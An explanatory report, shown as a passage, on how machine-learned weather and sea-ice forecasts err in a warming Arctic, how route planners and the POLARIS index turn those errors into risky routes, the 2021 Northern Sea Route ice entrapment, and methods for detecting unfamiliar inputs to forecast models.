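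Hahner and colleagues found that the network's forecasts stayed skilful for about a day longer than those of ECMWF's physics-based systems for nearly all the marine variables they evaluated. The network also responded in a physically consistent way to idealised starting conditions outside its training data. That is encouraging, but it does not show how skilful a year of forecasts would be in a warmer climate.

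Adding sea ice to a learned model will not protect it from changes in the analysis. In the May 2026 upgrade, ECMWF changed how its physics-based model represents snow on sea ice, which altered the near-surface temperatures in the analysis that AIFS starts from. The AIFS developers had only five months of trial data from the new system to include in training. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares AIFS version 2, started from the new analysis, with its predecessor, started from the old one, for January to March 2026, scoring each version against its own analysis. Version 2's error for Arctic air temperature was up to 30 per cent larger, and Chantry and colleagues conclude that the model had not fully learned the new temperatures over ice.

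As with a new satellite sensor, the data had changed even if the Arctic had not. The loss was less evident when Chantry and colleagues scored the forecasts against observations instead. By that measure, the version of AIFS that produces many forecasts at once was still generally more accurate for Arctic temperature than the upgraded physics-based model. But observations over sea ice are sparse, so they may be a poor test of the forecasts in the places where the analysis changed most.

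### Winters that resemble those of 15 to 20 years earlier

The cold bias also appears in forecasts of recent weather over land. In *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, Landsberg and Barnes (2025) examined Pangu-Weather, whose training data ended in 2017, and an earlier version of NVIDIA's FourCastNet, whose training data ended in 2015. They compared the models' forecasts of daily mean temperature over land, excluding Antarctica and Greenland, with ERA5 for December to February in the five winters from 2020–21 to 2024–25.

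FourCastNet's forecasts were too cold by an average of 0.35 K two days ahead and 0.45 K nine days ahead. Pangu-Weather's were too cold by 0.26 K and 0.07 K at those lead times. Landsberg and Barnes searched ERA5 for the five-year period whose winters most resembled the forecasts. The closest matches were 15 to 20 years earlier than the winters the models were predicting, and 20 to 25 years earlier in the eastern United States.

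In the nine-day forecasts, the bias was concentrated in the warmest conditions. For the warmest 10 per cent of temperatures, FourCastNet was too cold by 0.91 K and Pangu-Weather by 0.34 K. For the coldest 10 per cent, FourCastNet had almost no bias and Pangu-Weather was 0.12 K too warm. This may be because the training data contained two to three times as many temperatures cold enough to fall in the coldest 10 per cent of recent temperatures as temperatures warm enough to fall in the warmest 10 per cent.

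The bias may have other causes as well. If it came only from a pull that builds up over repeated steps, it should grow with lead time, but Pangu-Weather's bias shrank between day 2 and day 9, and by day 9 its forecasts for Asia were no longer too cold. The forecasts also started from the US weather service's analysis, while Landsberg and Barnes scored them against ERA5. A temperature difference between those two datasets would look like a forecast bias, especially after only two days. The study did not include a physics-based forecast from the same starting data, which would have shown how large that effect was.

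Landsberg and Barnes also tested ACE2, a learned model for simulating climate over decades. It was trained on data from 1940 to 2022, excluding the test period, 1996–2010. Although ACE2 takes the carbon dioxide concentration as an input and its training data included warmer years after 2010, it was 0.35 K too cold in the test winters. The bias was largest in the regions where winters had warmed most. A model can therefore be biased towards the average of its training data even when that data includes warmer conditions than those it is predicting. The Arctic has warmed faster than the rest of the world, so the bias could be larger there, but the study covered land temperatures and didn't test this over the Arctic Ocean.

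### The dispute over record-breaking weather

A bias of a few tenths of a degree will rarely endanger a ship, but a storm much stronger than forecast could. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026; preprint August 2025), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested whether learned models can predict values beyond any in their training data. They took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each grid square on land and each calendar month, then looked for later values that broke those records. They found 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind in 2020. Many of these cases came from neighbouring squares during the same event, such as the Siberian heatwave of early 2020.

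One study compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, another learned model, with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. Across all weather over land in 2020, the learned models predicted wind better than HRES at nearly all lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at nearly all lead times, although its advantage narrowed beyond five days. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the old record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit. These models also predicted too few records. The results for 2018 were similar.

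Comparing models only on cases where the observed weather broke a record can favour a model that predicts extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on cases where the forecast exceeded the old record, and HRES still did better.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that the comparison was between two different kinds of forecast. Learned models that give a single answer predict an average of the possible outcomes, for the same reason that MET-AICE smooths the ice edge, but HRES predicts one possible course of the weather. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit a ship, with a wind of 26 metres per second, or to miss it, with a wind of 10. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average, 18, so the learned model never predicts the storm. A physics-based model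 run once for each forecast might predict 26 half the time.

This explains why the learned models in Zhang and colleagues' study predicted too few records, but not why their errors on those records were larger. On the days when the storm hits, the average forecast is wrong by 8 metres per second each time. If the single run is no more than a random pick from the possible outcomes, it is exactly right on half of those days and wrong by 16 on the other half, so its root-mean-square error is 11.3. More generally, let m be the mean of the possible outcomes, s² their variance and y what actually happens. A run R picked at random has an expected squared error of

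E(R − y)² = (m − y)² + s²

which is never smaller than the squared error of the mean, even when y is a record. HRES must therefore have had some other advantage on the records. It might have been better informed, or it might have tended to predict more extreme values. Wessel and colleagues found that on heat records in 2022, HRES was warmer than the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with about half for a random pick.

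An ensemble is a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes. Wessel and colleagues compared the ensembles of two learned models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (the operational form of GenCast), with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They tested forecasts of air temperature over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. They used the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability of an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21 per cent better.

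The raw physics-based ensemble also missed more records completely. Between 39 and 45 per cent of record temperatures exceeded all its forecasts, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 per cent for WeatherGen. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to between 9 and 16 per cent. The correction improved its Brier score less, and that score remained worse than those of the learned models.

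The models' ranking depended on which dataset Wessel and colleagues treated as the truth. Their main results used ECMWF's operational analysis. When they used ERA5 instead, the learned models no longer had a consistent advantage, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. ERA5 contained 622,799 record cases and the operational analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. As a more independent check, they compared the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 weather stations. In that comparison, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records three days ahead was 10 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 7 per cent better.

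The two studies therefore don't directly contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues show that single forecasts from several older learned models predict record conditions poorly, while Wessel and colleagues show that newer learned ensembles can predict record heat at least as well as an established physics-based ensemble. Wessel and colleagues' results cover one variable in one year, and they don't claim that learned models can extrapolate without limit.

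Neither comparison includes the sea. Zhang and colleagues found the same ranking at high northern latitudes, but only over land. In Wessel and colleagues' maps of overall temperature skill, WeatherGen did worse than the physics-based ensemble towards the poles. GenCast's collapse in the simulated 2049 shows that a good score on record heat in 2022 doesn't guarantee stable polar forecasts in a much warmer climate.

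### Arctic wind, polar lows, icing and fog

*A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (Chen, Uebbing and colleagues, 2026) compared wind forecasts from GraphCast, FourCastNet 3 and HRES with measurements from 12 stations on the coast of Northern Norway, between 68 and 71 degrees north. The forecasts covered 2016 to 2022 and extended up to three days ahead. Across all conditions, the root-mean-square errors were nearly the same: 2.89 metres per second for HRES, 2.94 for GraphCast and 2.96 for FourCastNet 3.

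The learned models did not get noticeably worse after their training periods, which ended in 2016 and 2017. Their errors were highest in 2020, but so were those of HRES, so that year was probably harder to predict. Chen and colleagues also ran the learned models on years back to 2010 and found no significant difference between training years and later ones. This is one of the clearest cases of learned models keeping their accuracy over time in the Arctic, although it covers only about five years after training.

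When the stations measured winds of at least 10.8 metres per second (21 knots), all three models' forecasts were on average 5.0 to 5.5 metres per second too low, or about 40 per cent. Selecting hours with strong measured wind makes some underestimation likely even for a good forecast, but the models' skill in identifying strong winds also dropped sharply above force 8 on the Beaufort scale (a gale) and was negligible from force 10 upwards.

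Smoothing explains only a small part of this underestimate. FourCastNet 3 can produce many possible forecasts, and Chen and colleagues used one at random instead of the average. Its underestimate was the smallest, but only by about half a metre per second. HRES, which isn't an average either, had the largest. The more likely cause is the coarse grid. Its squares measured about 28 km from north to south, and mountains and fjords narrower than that can funnel the wind to speeds that the models don't represent. Chen and colleagues put HRES on this grid for the comparison, so its original forecasts may be better.

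Errors were generally smaller at exposed coastal stations than in fjords or on coastal ridges. At Andøya, on the open coast, the one-day forecast rose by about 0.7 metres per second for each extra metre per second of measured wind, compared with 0.25 to 0.38 at three of the more difficult stations. The open sea is probably more like Andøya, but narrow straits may be more like the other stations. The learned models started from ERA5, which isn't available in real time, so their results on a voyage could differ.

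Polar lows are harder to judge from these results. They are small, intense storms that form over the sea, often when cold air flows off the ice onto warmer water, and they typically last a day or two. A polar low 300 km across spans about 11 squares of a 28-kilometre grid, but AIFS does much of its computation on a coarser grid, where the same storm spans only about three squares of roughly 110 km. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which learned models tracked tropical cyclones well but underestimated the strongest ones, and the same could happen with polar lows. A model that doesn't represent sea ice might also misplace the conditions in which they form as the ice edge retreats. The tests on record heat don't measure either risk, because record heat tends to cover large areas and change slowly.

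Icing on a ship depends on both wind and temperature. Spray freezes onto the deck and rigging when the air is colder than the freezing point of sea water, about −1.8 °C. As a rough guide, the hazard increases with the wind speed multiplied by the number of degrees below that point. If the real wind is 18 metres per second and the air is at −8 °C, the product is 18 × 6.2, or about 112. A forecast with a wind 5 metres per second too low and air half a degree too cold gives 13 × 6.7, or about 87, which is still 22 per cent too low because the cold bias offsets only a little of the wind error.

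Fog depends on a small difference between air temperature and dew point, the temperature at which the air becomes saturated. When they are half a degree apart near 0 °C, relative humidity is about 96 per cent, and cooling the air by that half degree can produce fog. A bias that barely affects a temperature score could therefore cause a model to forecast false fog or, if the model is too warm or too dry, miss real fog. Fog also depends on low cloud, water surface temperature and the position of the ice edge, and scores for temperature or wind alone don't show how well a model combines these factors.

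## How a forecast error becomes a dangerous route

A forecast error endangers a ship if it leads the crew into ice that the hull can't withstand or the engine can't push through. Route programs make this more likely than you would expect from the average error, because they compare many forecast values and build the route from the most favourable ones.

### From a grid of cells to a route

*Autonomous Passage Planning for a Polar Vessel* (Smith, Hall and colleagues, 2022) describes a route planner developed at the British Antarctic Survey for the research ship *Sir David Attenborough*. Most of its examples are Antarctic, but it also includes routes in the Arctic Ocean and the Baltic.

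The program first divides the sea into rectangular cells, and splits a cell into four if conditions vary widely within it. It stores the average conditions for each cell and removes any cell that is too shallow or whose average ice concentration exceeds the ship's limit. A cell that is half open water and half 90 per cent ice averages 45 per cent, so the program can keep a cell containing ice that the ship can't get through. Splitting cells reduces this problem, but can't capture variation finer than the resolution of the ice map.

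For each remaining cell, the program calculates the resistance of the ice:

R = ½ k Frᵇ ρ B h V² Cⁿ, where Fr = V / √(g h C)

Here V is the ship's speed, B its width, h the ice thickness, ρ the ice density, C the ice concentration as a fraction and g gravitational acceleration. The constants k, b and n depend on the shape of the hull. The program sets a maximum safe force, based on the harshest ice the ship is expected to cross, and works out the speed at which the resistance reaches that limit. If that speed is below the ship's open-water speed, the ship has to slow down.

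If we assume for simplicity that b = 0 and n = 2, the safe speed is proportional to 1/(C√h). Suppose the forecast shows 60 per cent ice cover that is 50 cm thick, in which the ship can safely make 10 knots. If the actual ice cover is 80 per cent and 80 cm thick, the ship can safely make only about 6 knots, and a stretch of 120 nautical miles takes 20 hours instead of 12.

Fuel use depends on both speed and resistance. In Smith and colleagues' model, it is higher at the ice fringe than inside low-concentration ice. At concentrations of about 40 to 50 per cent, resistance rises sharply but the ship has not yet slowed much, so it burns more fuel to keep its speed. A small error in the position of the ice edge can therefore change which route appears to use the least fuel.

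The search uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method from 1959. Starting from the departure point, the program repeatedly takes the cell it can reach with the lowest total score, and calculates the score of going on from there to each neighbour. When it reaches the destination, it has found the lowest-scoring path on the grid. It then smooths out the zigzags that the grid creates. Smoothing can take the route through cells not on the original path, so the ice limit has to apply to those as well.

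The route search is exact, but its inputs are approximate. For the Antarctic routes, Smith and colleagues used satellite measurements of ice concentration, currents averaged over 2005 to 2010, and coarse estimates of ice thickness based on past observations. They had not yet included wind. Other projects use forecasts. DLR's *Pilot project provides automated shipping routes through drifting sea ice* describes routes calculated from satellite data and 72-hour ice drift forecasts, at a resolution of 160 metres. Navigators on the German research icebreaker *Polarstern* received these routes through an app. *Time series prediction of gridded sea ice concentration* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a learned model that forecasts ice concentration on large grids for route planning.

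Some forecasts for planners cover whole stretches of the route. In *Statistical Modeling of Arctic Sea Ice Concentrations for Northern Sea Route Shipping*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2023) divided the route into eight segments and predicted the monthly mean ice concentration in each up to 2025. Their model, fitted to reanalysis data from 1980 to 2022, removes trend and season and assumes that the remaining variation keeps the same statistical properties. They checked the forecasts against climate simulations, which is a weaker test than comparing them with the ice that later formed. A segment mean can also hide a closed strait. If a segment is nine tenths open water and one tenth solid ice, its mean concentration is only 10 per cent, but a ship can't get through if that ice blocks a strait on its route.

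### The POLARIS check

A planner's safety limit can be a simple maximum concentration or a risk index such as POLARIS. IMO's *Guidance on Methodologies for Assessing Operational Capabilities and Limitations in Ice* (2016) defines the index, called the Risk Index Outcome or RIO, as

RIO = (C₁ × RIV₁) + (C₂ × RIV₂) + … + (Cₙ × RIVₙ)

Each C is the share of the area, in tenths, that one type of ice covers, and each RIV is that type's risk value for the ship's class. Open water counts as a type and always has a value of 3. The values for ice range from 3 for the strongest ships in thin ice to −8 for the weakest ships in thick old ice.

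The table gives an illustrative cell for a ship of class IC, a light Finnish-Swedish ice class roughly equivalent to the Russian class Ice2. The actual ice concentration is 80 per cent instead of the forecast 70, and each kind of ice is about 10 cm thicker than forecast.

| Ice type | Risk value for IC | Forecast, tenths | Actual, tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Grey-white ice, 15–30 cm | 0 | 3 | 0 |
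| Thin first-year ice, 30–50 cm | −1 | 4 | 4 |
| Thin first-year ice, 50–70 cm | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| **RIO** | | **+5** | **−6** |

The forecast gives a score of 9 + 0 − 4 = 5, but the actual ice gives 6 − 4 − 8 = −6. For a ship of this class, a score of zero or more means normal operation. Any negative score means "operation subject to special consideration", which calls for extreme caution, and IMO advises planners to avoid such ice. Ships in the stronger polar classes, PC1 to PC7, may proceed at reduced speed if the score is below zero but no lower than −10. For PC6 and PC7, the recommended limit is 3 knots.

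In this cell, the thickness error matters more than the concentration error. The score would be +2, still in the normal range, if only the concentration forecast were wrong, and −2 if only the thickness forecast were wrong.

Misidentifying the type of ice also changes the score. For an IC ship, a cell with seven tenths open water and three tenths thick old ice scores 21 − 24 = −3. If a charting model labels the old ice as thick first-year ice, as the models tested by Azad and colleagues usually did, the cell scores 21 − 15 = +6.

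IMO also lets planners add 10 to a score calculated from past ice data if an icebreaker will escort the ship, but warns that the real benefit varies a lot. The addition raises a cell's score from −6 to +4, for example, so the plan is acceptable only if the icebreaker arrives.

The guidance describes POLARIS as decision support, not a "Go/No Go" tool, and leaves the decision to qualified people on board. A route program that removes every cell with a score below zero turns POLARIS into a go/no-go rule. Guidelines from the Government of Canada (2025) list POLARIS as one of three methods for judging what a ship can do in ice. Another, the Zone Date System, sets calendar dates for each area and type of ship, so it relies on the ice following the pattern of past seasons.

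Those seasons can vary widely. In *Polar class ship accessibility to Arctic seas north of the Bering Strait*, Vlietstra, Hinrichs and colleagues (2023) calculated POLARIS scores from US ice charts for 2012 to 2022. The area open to PC7 ships in February grew by about 77,000 square kilometres a year, but the area open in November shrank for all three ship classes they studied. A model that had learned only that access improves over time would have been wrong about November, the end of the shipping season.

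### Why the cheapest route tends to be worse than forecast

Suppose a program compares two routes that would each take 100 hours and chooses the one with the shorter forecast. Each forecast is equally likely to be 10 hours too low or 10 hours too high, independently of the other. In three cases out of four, at least one forecast is 90 hours, and the program chooses that route. Otherwise, both forecasts are 110 hours. The average forecast for the chosen route is therefore 95 hours, although the voyage always takes 100. With ten such routes, the average falls to just over 90 hours.

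Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. It doesn't require a biased forecast. Let cᵢ be the true cost of route i and eᵢ the forecast error, which is zero on average for every route. Let s be the route with the lowest forecast cost and m the route with the lowest true cost. Then

c_s + e_s ≤ c_m + e_m

because the program chose s. Taking averages, and using the fact that e_m is zero on average, gives

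E(e_s) ≤ c_m − E(c_s) ≤ 0

The last step holds because no route costs less than m. So on average, the forecast for the chosen route is either correct or too optimistic.

As forecast errors grow, the forecast for the chosen route falls further below the actual time. In the two-route example, if changing ice doubles the errors from 10 to 20 hours, that forecast is on average 10 hours too low instead of 5. A crew that added a margin based on past voyages would have only half the margin it needed.

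Safety limits can fail in the same way. Suppose ten passages through a belt of ice are all closed to a ship, and the forecast wrongly shows each as open one time in ten. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passage appears open is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. When that happens and the only alternative is a long detour, the program will send the ship towards a closed passage. In practice, one wrong wind forecast can affect several neighbouring passages at once, so the errors are less independent and the chance is lower. It would be 10 per cent if all ten forecasts were always right or wrong together.

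When the forecast wrongly shows an open passage as closed, the error is less dangerous than the opposite one but harder to discover, because the ship goes another way and nobody on board learns of the mistake. A forecast can therefore be unbiased over the whole map and still be too optimistic along the routes that the program chose. Developers who want to know how far a crew can trust a planned route should check the forecasts along those routes as well as over the whole map.

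### Learning from voyages that masters chose to make

A ship-performance model fitted to logs has a related problem, because the logs cover only ice that captains chose to enter. They contain little heavy ice, so the model has to extrapolate to predict the ship's speed in it. This selection can also bias predictions for moderate ice, even though the logs have plenty of records of it.

Suppose that half of all ice at 70 per cent concentration is soft and half is hard, and that the map does not distinguish them. A ship needs 10 hours to cross 100 nautical miles of the soft ice and 25 hours to cross the hard. Masters can judge the ice by eye, so 90 per cent of the crossings in the logs are through soft ice, and the average logged crossing takes 11.5 hours. If a planner sent ships into this ice by concentration alone, their crossings would average 17.5 hours.

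Replacing the master's judgement with the planner's output therefore causes a concept shift, even if the Arctic doesn't change. To correct the shift, developers need to record what the master could see, such as the hardness of the ice, or collect data from crossings that masters did not select.

A physical resistance formula is less prone to this bias, but developers still need to compare it with real voyages. Wu and colleagues mention two performance models that another team verified and built into a planning tool for a cargo ship's summer voyages on the Northern Sea Route. A model's agreement with summer voyages would be only weak evidence that it can predict how a ship moves through new ice in November.

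Developers can also derive routes directly from ship tracking records. Most large ships broadcast their position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), so a program can find and suggest the paths that ships usually take. These records leave out the places that masters avoided. Vlietstra and colleagues found that areas of the Arctic that had become more accessible did not carry heavy traffic. They suggest that these areas may lie away from preferred routes or behind ice that ships can't cross. A model trained on tracks alone could not distinguish areas that ships avoid because they are dangerous from areas that ships have no reason to visit.

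Ship tracks can also make dangerous ice appear passable. *The situation in the eastern part of the Northern Sea Route* (Centre for High North Logistics, 2021) describes five cargo ships that followed an icebreaker through the ice in November 2021, first at about 6 knots and later at 1 to 2. A model that learned from the cargo ships' tracks without matching them to the icebreaker's would predict that such ships can cross this ice alone. In the same period, the nuclear-powered container ship *Sevmorput* crossed the East Siberian Sea without help or delay, but its track would be a poor guide for a weaker ship.

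A ship that is beset, meaning held fast in ice and unable to manoeuvre, can still appear to be sailing because it moves with the ice. *Sea Ice Processes in the Russian Arctic Seas in Autumn of 2021* (Mironov, Klyachkin and colleagues, 2021) reports that ice in narrow straits can drift at 1.5 to 2.5 knots, and shows the track of a cargo ship that drifted at such speeds east of the Vilkitsky Strait. In tracking data, this drift is hard to distinguish from slow progress behind an icebreaker.

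### Ships caught by ice in November 2021

The trouble for those ships began around 25 October 2021. High North News' *Early Winter Freeze Traps Ships in Arctic Ice, Highlighting Weak Safety Regime* (2021) counts 24 ships that got stuck and needed icebreaker help over about four weeks. Vlietstra and colleagues give at least 18 for November alone. For most of that time, one nuclear icebreaker, the *Vaygach*, had to serve the whole eastern part of the route. A second left Murmansk on 16 November, but the trouble lasted until late December, when Rosatom sent more icebreakers, according to The Barents Observer's *One year after the crisis, there is again early ice* (2022).

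Russia's ministry for the development of the Far East blamed an incorrect ice forecast, High North News reports. The route's operators said the early ice had surprised them, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Scrambles to Escort Ships Stuck in Arctic Shipping Route* (2021). Mironov and colleagues assess the forecasts more favourably, but they work at the Arctic and Antarctic Research Institute, which made them.

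On 20 August, the institute had predicted when lasting ice would begin to form at 16 places along the route. It counted 12 of the predictions as correct under its own rules, including all nine in the Laptev and East Siberian seas. The worst errors were at three places in the Chukchi Sea, where ice formed 18 to 26 days earlier than predicted. Mironov and colleagues attribute these errors to a sudden local change in the weather in late September, which carried leftover summer ice into the area. The fourth error was at Dikson in the Kara Sea, where ice formed nine days later than predicted.

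The scoring rules are lenient and allow an error of up to 10 days at some places. At Cape Billings in the East Siberian Sea, ice formed 8 to 10 days earlier than predicted, and the forecast still counted as correct. But most of the predicted dates for the East Siberian Sea were close, and many of the stuck ships were there. The institute had also predicted that new ice in that sea would be 20 to 25 cm thick by 18 to 22 October. Mironov and colleagues argue that ships of low ice class should therefore have planned to finish their work there by about 20 October. The forecasts were public, yet several cargo ships were still heading east through the sea in November.

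Whether the ice formed early depends on which years it is compared with. Mironov and colleagues found that it formed later than the long-term average in every Russian Arctic sea, by 5 to 10 days in the East Siberian Sea. S&P Global's *Russia rescues ships in Arctic as it mulls Northern Sea Route ban* (2021) reports that the ice formed two weeks earlier than in the previous seven years, and NSIDC (2021) also described it as relatively early compared with recent years. The head of Atomflot, which operates the nuclear icebreakers, told S&P Global that favourable ice in past years had given some shipowners a distorted impression of how to work on the route.

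A learned model trained only on those recent years could have made the same mistake. According to Mironov and colleagues, no summer ice had been left over on the route in the previous five years, so the model would have had no example of it.

The condition of the ice mattered as well as the date it froze. In *Difficulties with the passage of ships along the North Sea Route* (2021), published by the Investment Portal of the Arctic Zone of the Russian Federation, an official of the Russian weather service said that strong winds had stacked the ice in layers and snow had added slush, which ships struggle to push through. Hervé Baudu, a professor at the French Maritime Academy, told High North News that the pressure of the pack ice trapped the ships more than its thickness did.

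The official short-range forecasts did not capture this well. They come from a numerical model that predicts ice conditions up to five days ahead and then classes each of 28 areas as ice-free, light, medium or heavy. Mironov and colleagues put the accuracy of these classes at 90 to 95 per cent, but their test period ended in October 2021, before most of the trouble. The forecasts missed real changes of class about twice as often as they predicted false ones. The classes also leave out drift, pressure and the ridges that form where colliding floes pile up.

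In winter, an area counts as light if ice thicker than about 70 cm, together with old ice, covers no more than 30 per cent of it, so an area completely covered by ice 50 to 70 cm thick is classed as light. POLARIS scores that area at 10 × (−2) = −20 for a class IC ship. High North News found that the entire route was classed as light while the ships were stuck.

POLARIS would not have flagged every case either. The bulk carrier *Kumpula*, one of the ships that needed an escort, had the Russian ice class Arc4, which is roughly equivalent to the Finnish-Swedish class IA. For IA, ice 50 to 70 cm thick has a risk value of zero, so even complete cover gives a score of zero and counts as normal operation. The index uses the type and amount of ice to rate the risk of damage to the ship, but a ship strong enough for that ice can still get stuck when the wind presses the floes together.

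Decisions ashore made matters worse. CHNL blames late deliveries to the port of Pevek and the shortage of icebreakers, and thinks the ships would have faced delays even without the transit traffic. The rules barred at least three ships from the route after 15 November because of their low ice classes, and Baudu faulted the authorities for letting weak ships sail. A better forecast might have kept some ships away, but a second icebreaker would still have been unavailable.

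### The accident record

None of these accounts attributes the events of 2021 to a learned model. The short-range forecasts came from a numerical model, and Mironov and colleagues do not mention machine learning when they discuss the long-range forecasts. The accounts also do not establish whether investigators have traced any other Arctic accident to a learned model.

It is hard to find out from public records whether a learned model has led a ship into dangerous ice. Vlietstra and colleagues cite more than 58 cases of ships trapped in ice on the Northern Sea Route between 2013 and 2017. The route's administration reported more than 100 safety violations in 2017 but stopped publishing its list of incidents in 2018, according to High North News. Even a complete list would not necessarily record which forecast or route program a crew had used. The evidence that a learned model could lead a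 ship into dangerous ice therefore comes from measured forecast errors and how route programs use forecasts, not from a documented accident.

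## Detecting inputs the model was not trained for

A crew would be less likely to follow a bad forecast into the ice if they knew that conditions were unlike the model's training data, but they may not be able to tell from the forecast itself. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) describes "silent extrapolation", in which a deep neural network given an input unlike its training data still produces an orderly, plausible result. An ice map for unfamiliar conditions can therefore look as convincing as any other.

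Developers can add a detector, which gives each input x a score s(x) that is higher for stranger inputs. It raises an alarm when

s(x) > τ

where τ is a threshold. Developers usually choose τ using normal cases that they kept out of training. If 95 per cent of those cases score below τ, the detector will raise a false alarm on about 5 per cent of normal inputs. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more unfamiliar inputs. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, advise developers to set targets for both rates instead of asking for a "robust" detector.

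A model with written operating limits still needs a detector. The operational design domain of an automated function is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work safely, for example ice cover of up to 60 per cent and wind of up to 20 metres per second. Hodge and colleagues point out that training data can leave gaps inside such limits. A model might have been trained on many examples of dense ice and many of strong wind, but none of both together.

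### How detectors score an input

One common score comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. Developers train it on normal data, so it learns to rebuild the patterns that are common there. The score is the reconstruction error, the distance between the input x and the rebuilt version x̂:

s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖

The autoencoder that compresses ice maps in IceBench-S2S rebuilt them with an average error of about 1.25 percentage points. If it rebuilt a new map with an error of 4 points, that map would probably contain a pattern that was rare in training. This test is less accurate for inputs near the boundary of the training data, according to Hodge and colleagues. An autoencoder can also rebuild some strange inputs well, especially simple ones, so the test can miss them.

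A detector can also measure how far an input lies from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance, D, takes into account how the inputs usually vary together. For two inputs with correlation ρ, let z₁ and z₂ be their values in standard deviations from their training averages. Then

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the inputs are yesterday's wind speed and yesterday's ice drift, with a correlation of 0.8. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, the squared Mahalanobis distance, D², is 2.5. If the wind is 1.5 standard deviations below average and the drift is 1.5 above, D² is 22.5. With normally distributed inputs, D² exceeds 6 on only 5 per cent of ordinary days, so the detector flags the day with light wind and fast ice. Neither value is unusual alone, but together they suggest that the ice has become thinner or looser.

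For maps and images, developers often calculate distances between features a network has extracted, or the distance to the nearest training examples. Hodge and colleagues also describe camera detectors that compare a scene with text descriptions.

Developers can train the same network several times from different random starting values, forming an ensemble, and use the disagreement among its predictions as a score. The predictions tend to agree where the training data determined the answer and to differ elsewhere. To check whether the disagreement matches the real error, forecasters divide the ensemble's spread by the root-mean-square error of its average forecast. *Ensemble Graph Neural Networks for Probabilistic Sea Surface Temperature Forecasting* (2026) explains that a ratio near 1 indicates good calibration and a lower ratio indicates that the predictions vary too little. If the spread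 in the ice edge's position is 5 km and the error is 20 km, the ratio is 0.25, and a crew relying on the spread would expect a quarter of the real error.

The usual spread also depends on location. In *Njord* (2026), a learned ocean model, the spread in ice concentration is higher near the ice edge because the edge's position differs slightly between forecasts. A detector with one threshold for the whole map could therefore flag the ice edge every day. Developers can avoid this by comparing the spread at each point with its normal value at that distance from the edge.

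Evidence from ice charting is mixed. *Uncertainty-Aware Sea-Ice Type Mapping with Multiple Ice Charts* (Alkaee Taleghan and Barrett, 2026) tested whether a model is less certain where experts disagree about the type of ice. The study used 404 radar scenes from 2025, each charted by at least two of four national ice services. Disagreement within ensembles of three networks was a poor predictor of disagreement between the services. Given one pixel on which the services disagreed and one on which they agreed, the best ensemble gave the disputed pixel the higher uncertainty score 61 per cent of the time. Most of the other ensembles were close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

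Another score, entropy, measures how evenly a model divides its probability among the ice types. Its correlation with the experts' disagreement reached 0.70 in the best version within 10 km of the ice edge, but no version exceeded 0.26 over whole scenes. A network trained directly to predict the disagreement reached only 0.24, so the images may contain little information about it. The experiment tested ambiguous ice rather than ice unlike the training data, so it is only indirect evidence about detecting distribution shift.

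Alkaee Taleghan and Barrett also had their models list several possible ice types for each pixel, aiming to include the right one 90 per cent of the time. The lists did so for 88 to 94 per cent of pixels, but contained about four types on average, compared with 1.6 in the services' own main answers. They included the right type 4 to 11 percentage points less often where the services disagreed, so lists that meet the target on average can still miss it where the ice type is most in doubt.

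The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, uses forecast errors instead of inputs. Each time an outcome becomes known, a program adds the forecast's error, eₜ, to a running total and subtracts an allowance, k, for ordinary variation. The total never falls below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k)

The alarm goes off when Sₜ exceeds a threshold h. Suppose the daily errors of a drift forecast average zero, with a standard deviation of 4 km. The ice then thins and drifts an average of 4 km a day further than forecast. An alarm that responds only to single errors above 12 km would take about 44 days to go off. A CUSUM with k = 2 km and h = 20 km would take about 10 days. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, each alarm would go off by mistake about once every two years or less often. Real errors tend to persist from one day to the next, so false alarms would be more frequent.

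### ODDIT's one-minute look ahead

*Digital Twin-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (Isaku, Sartaj and Ali, 2025) presents ODDIT, a detector meant to give a warning before a vessel reaches an unfamiliar state. The paper cites earlier work that used CUSUM to monitor trajectory predictions for road vehicles.

ODDIT combines two networks, both trained only on normal sailing. A recurrent neural network, which processes a series step by step, takes the vessel's last 60 one-second states and its control settings, such as rudder angle, and predicts the next 60 states. Each state includes speed, heading and rate of turn, and for some vessels roll and pitch. An autoencoder then compresses and rebuilds each predicted state, and the reconstruction error is the score. The threshold is the average error in training plus three standard deviations.

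The team says it chose this threshold to reduce missed detections, accepting slightly more false alarms. But a threshold so far above the average would normally lead to more missed detections and fewer false alarms.

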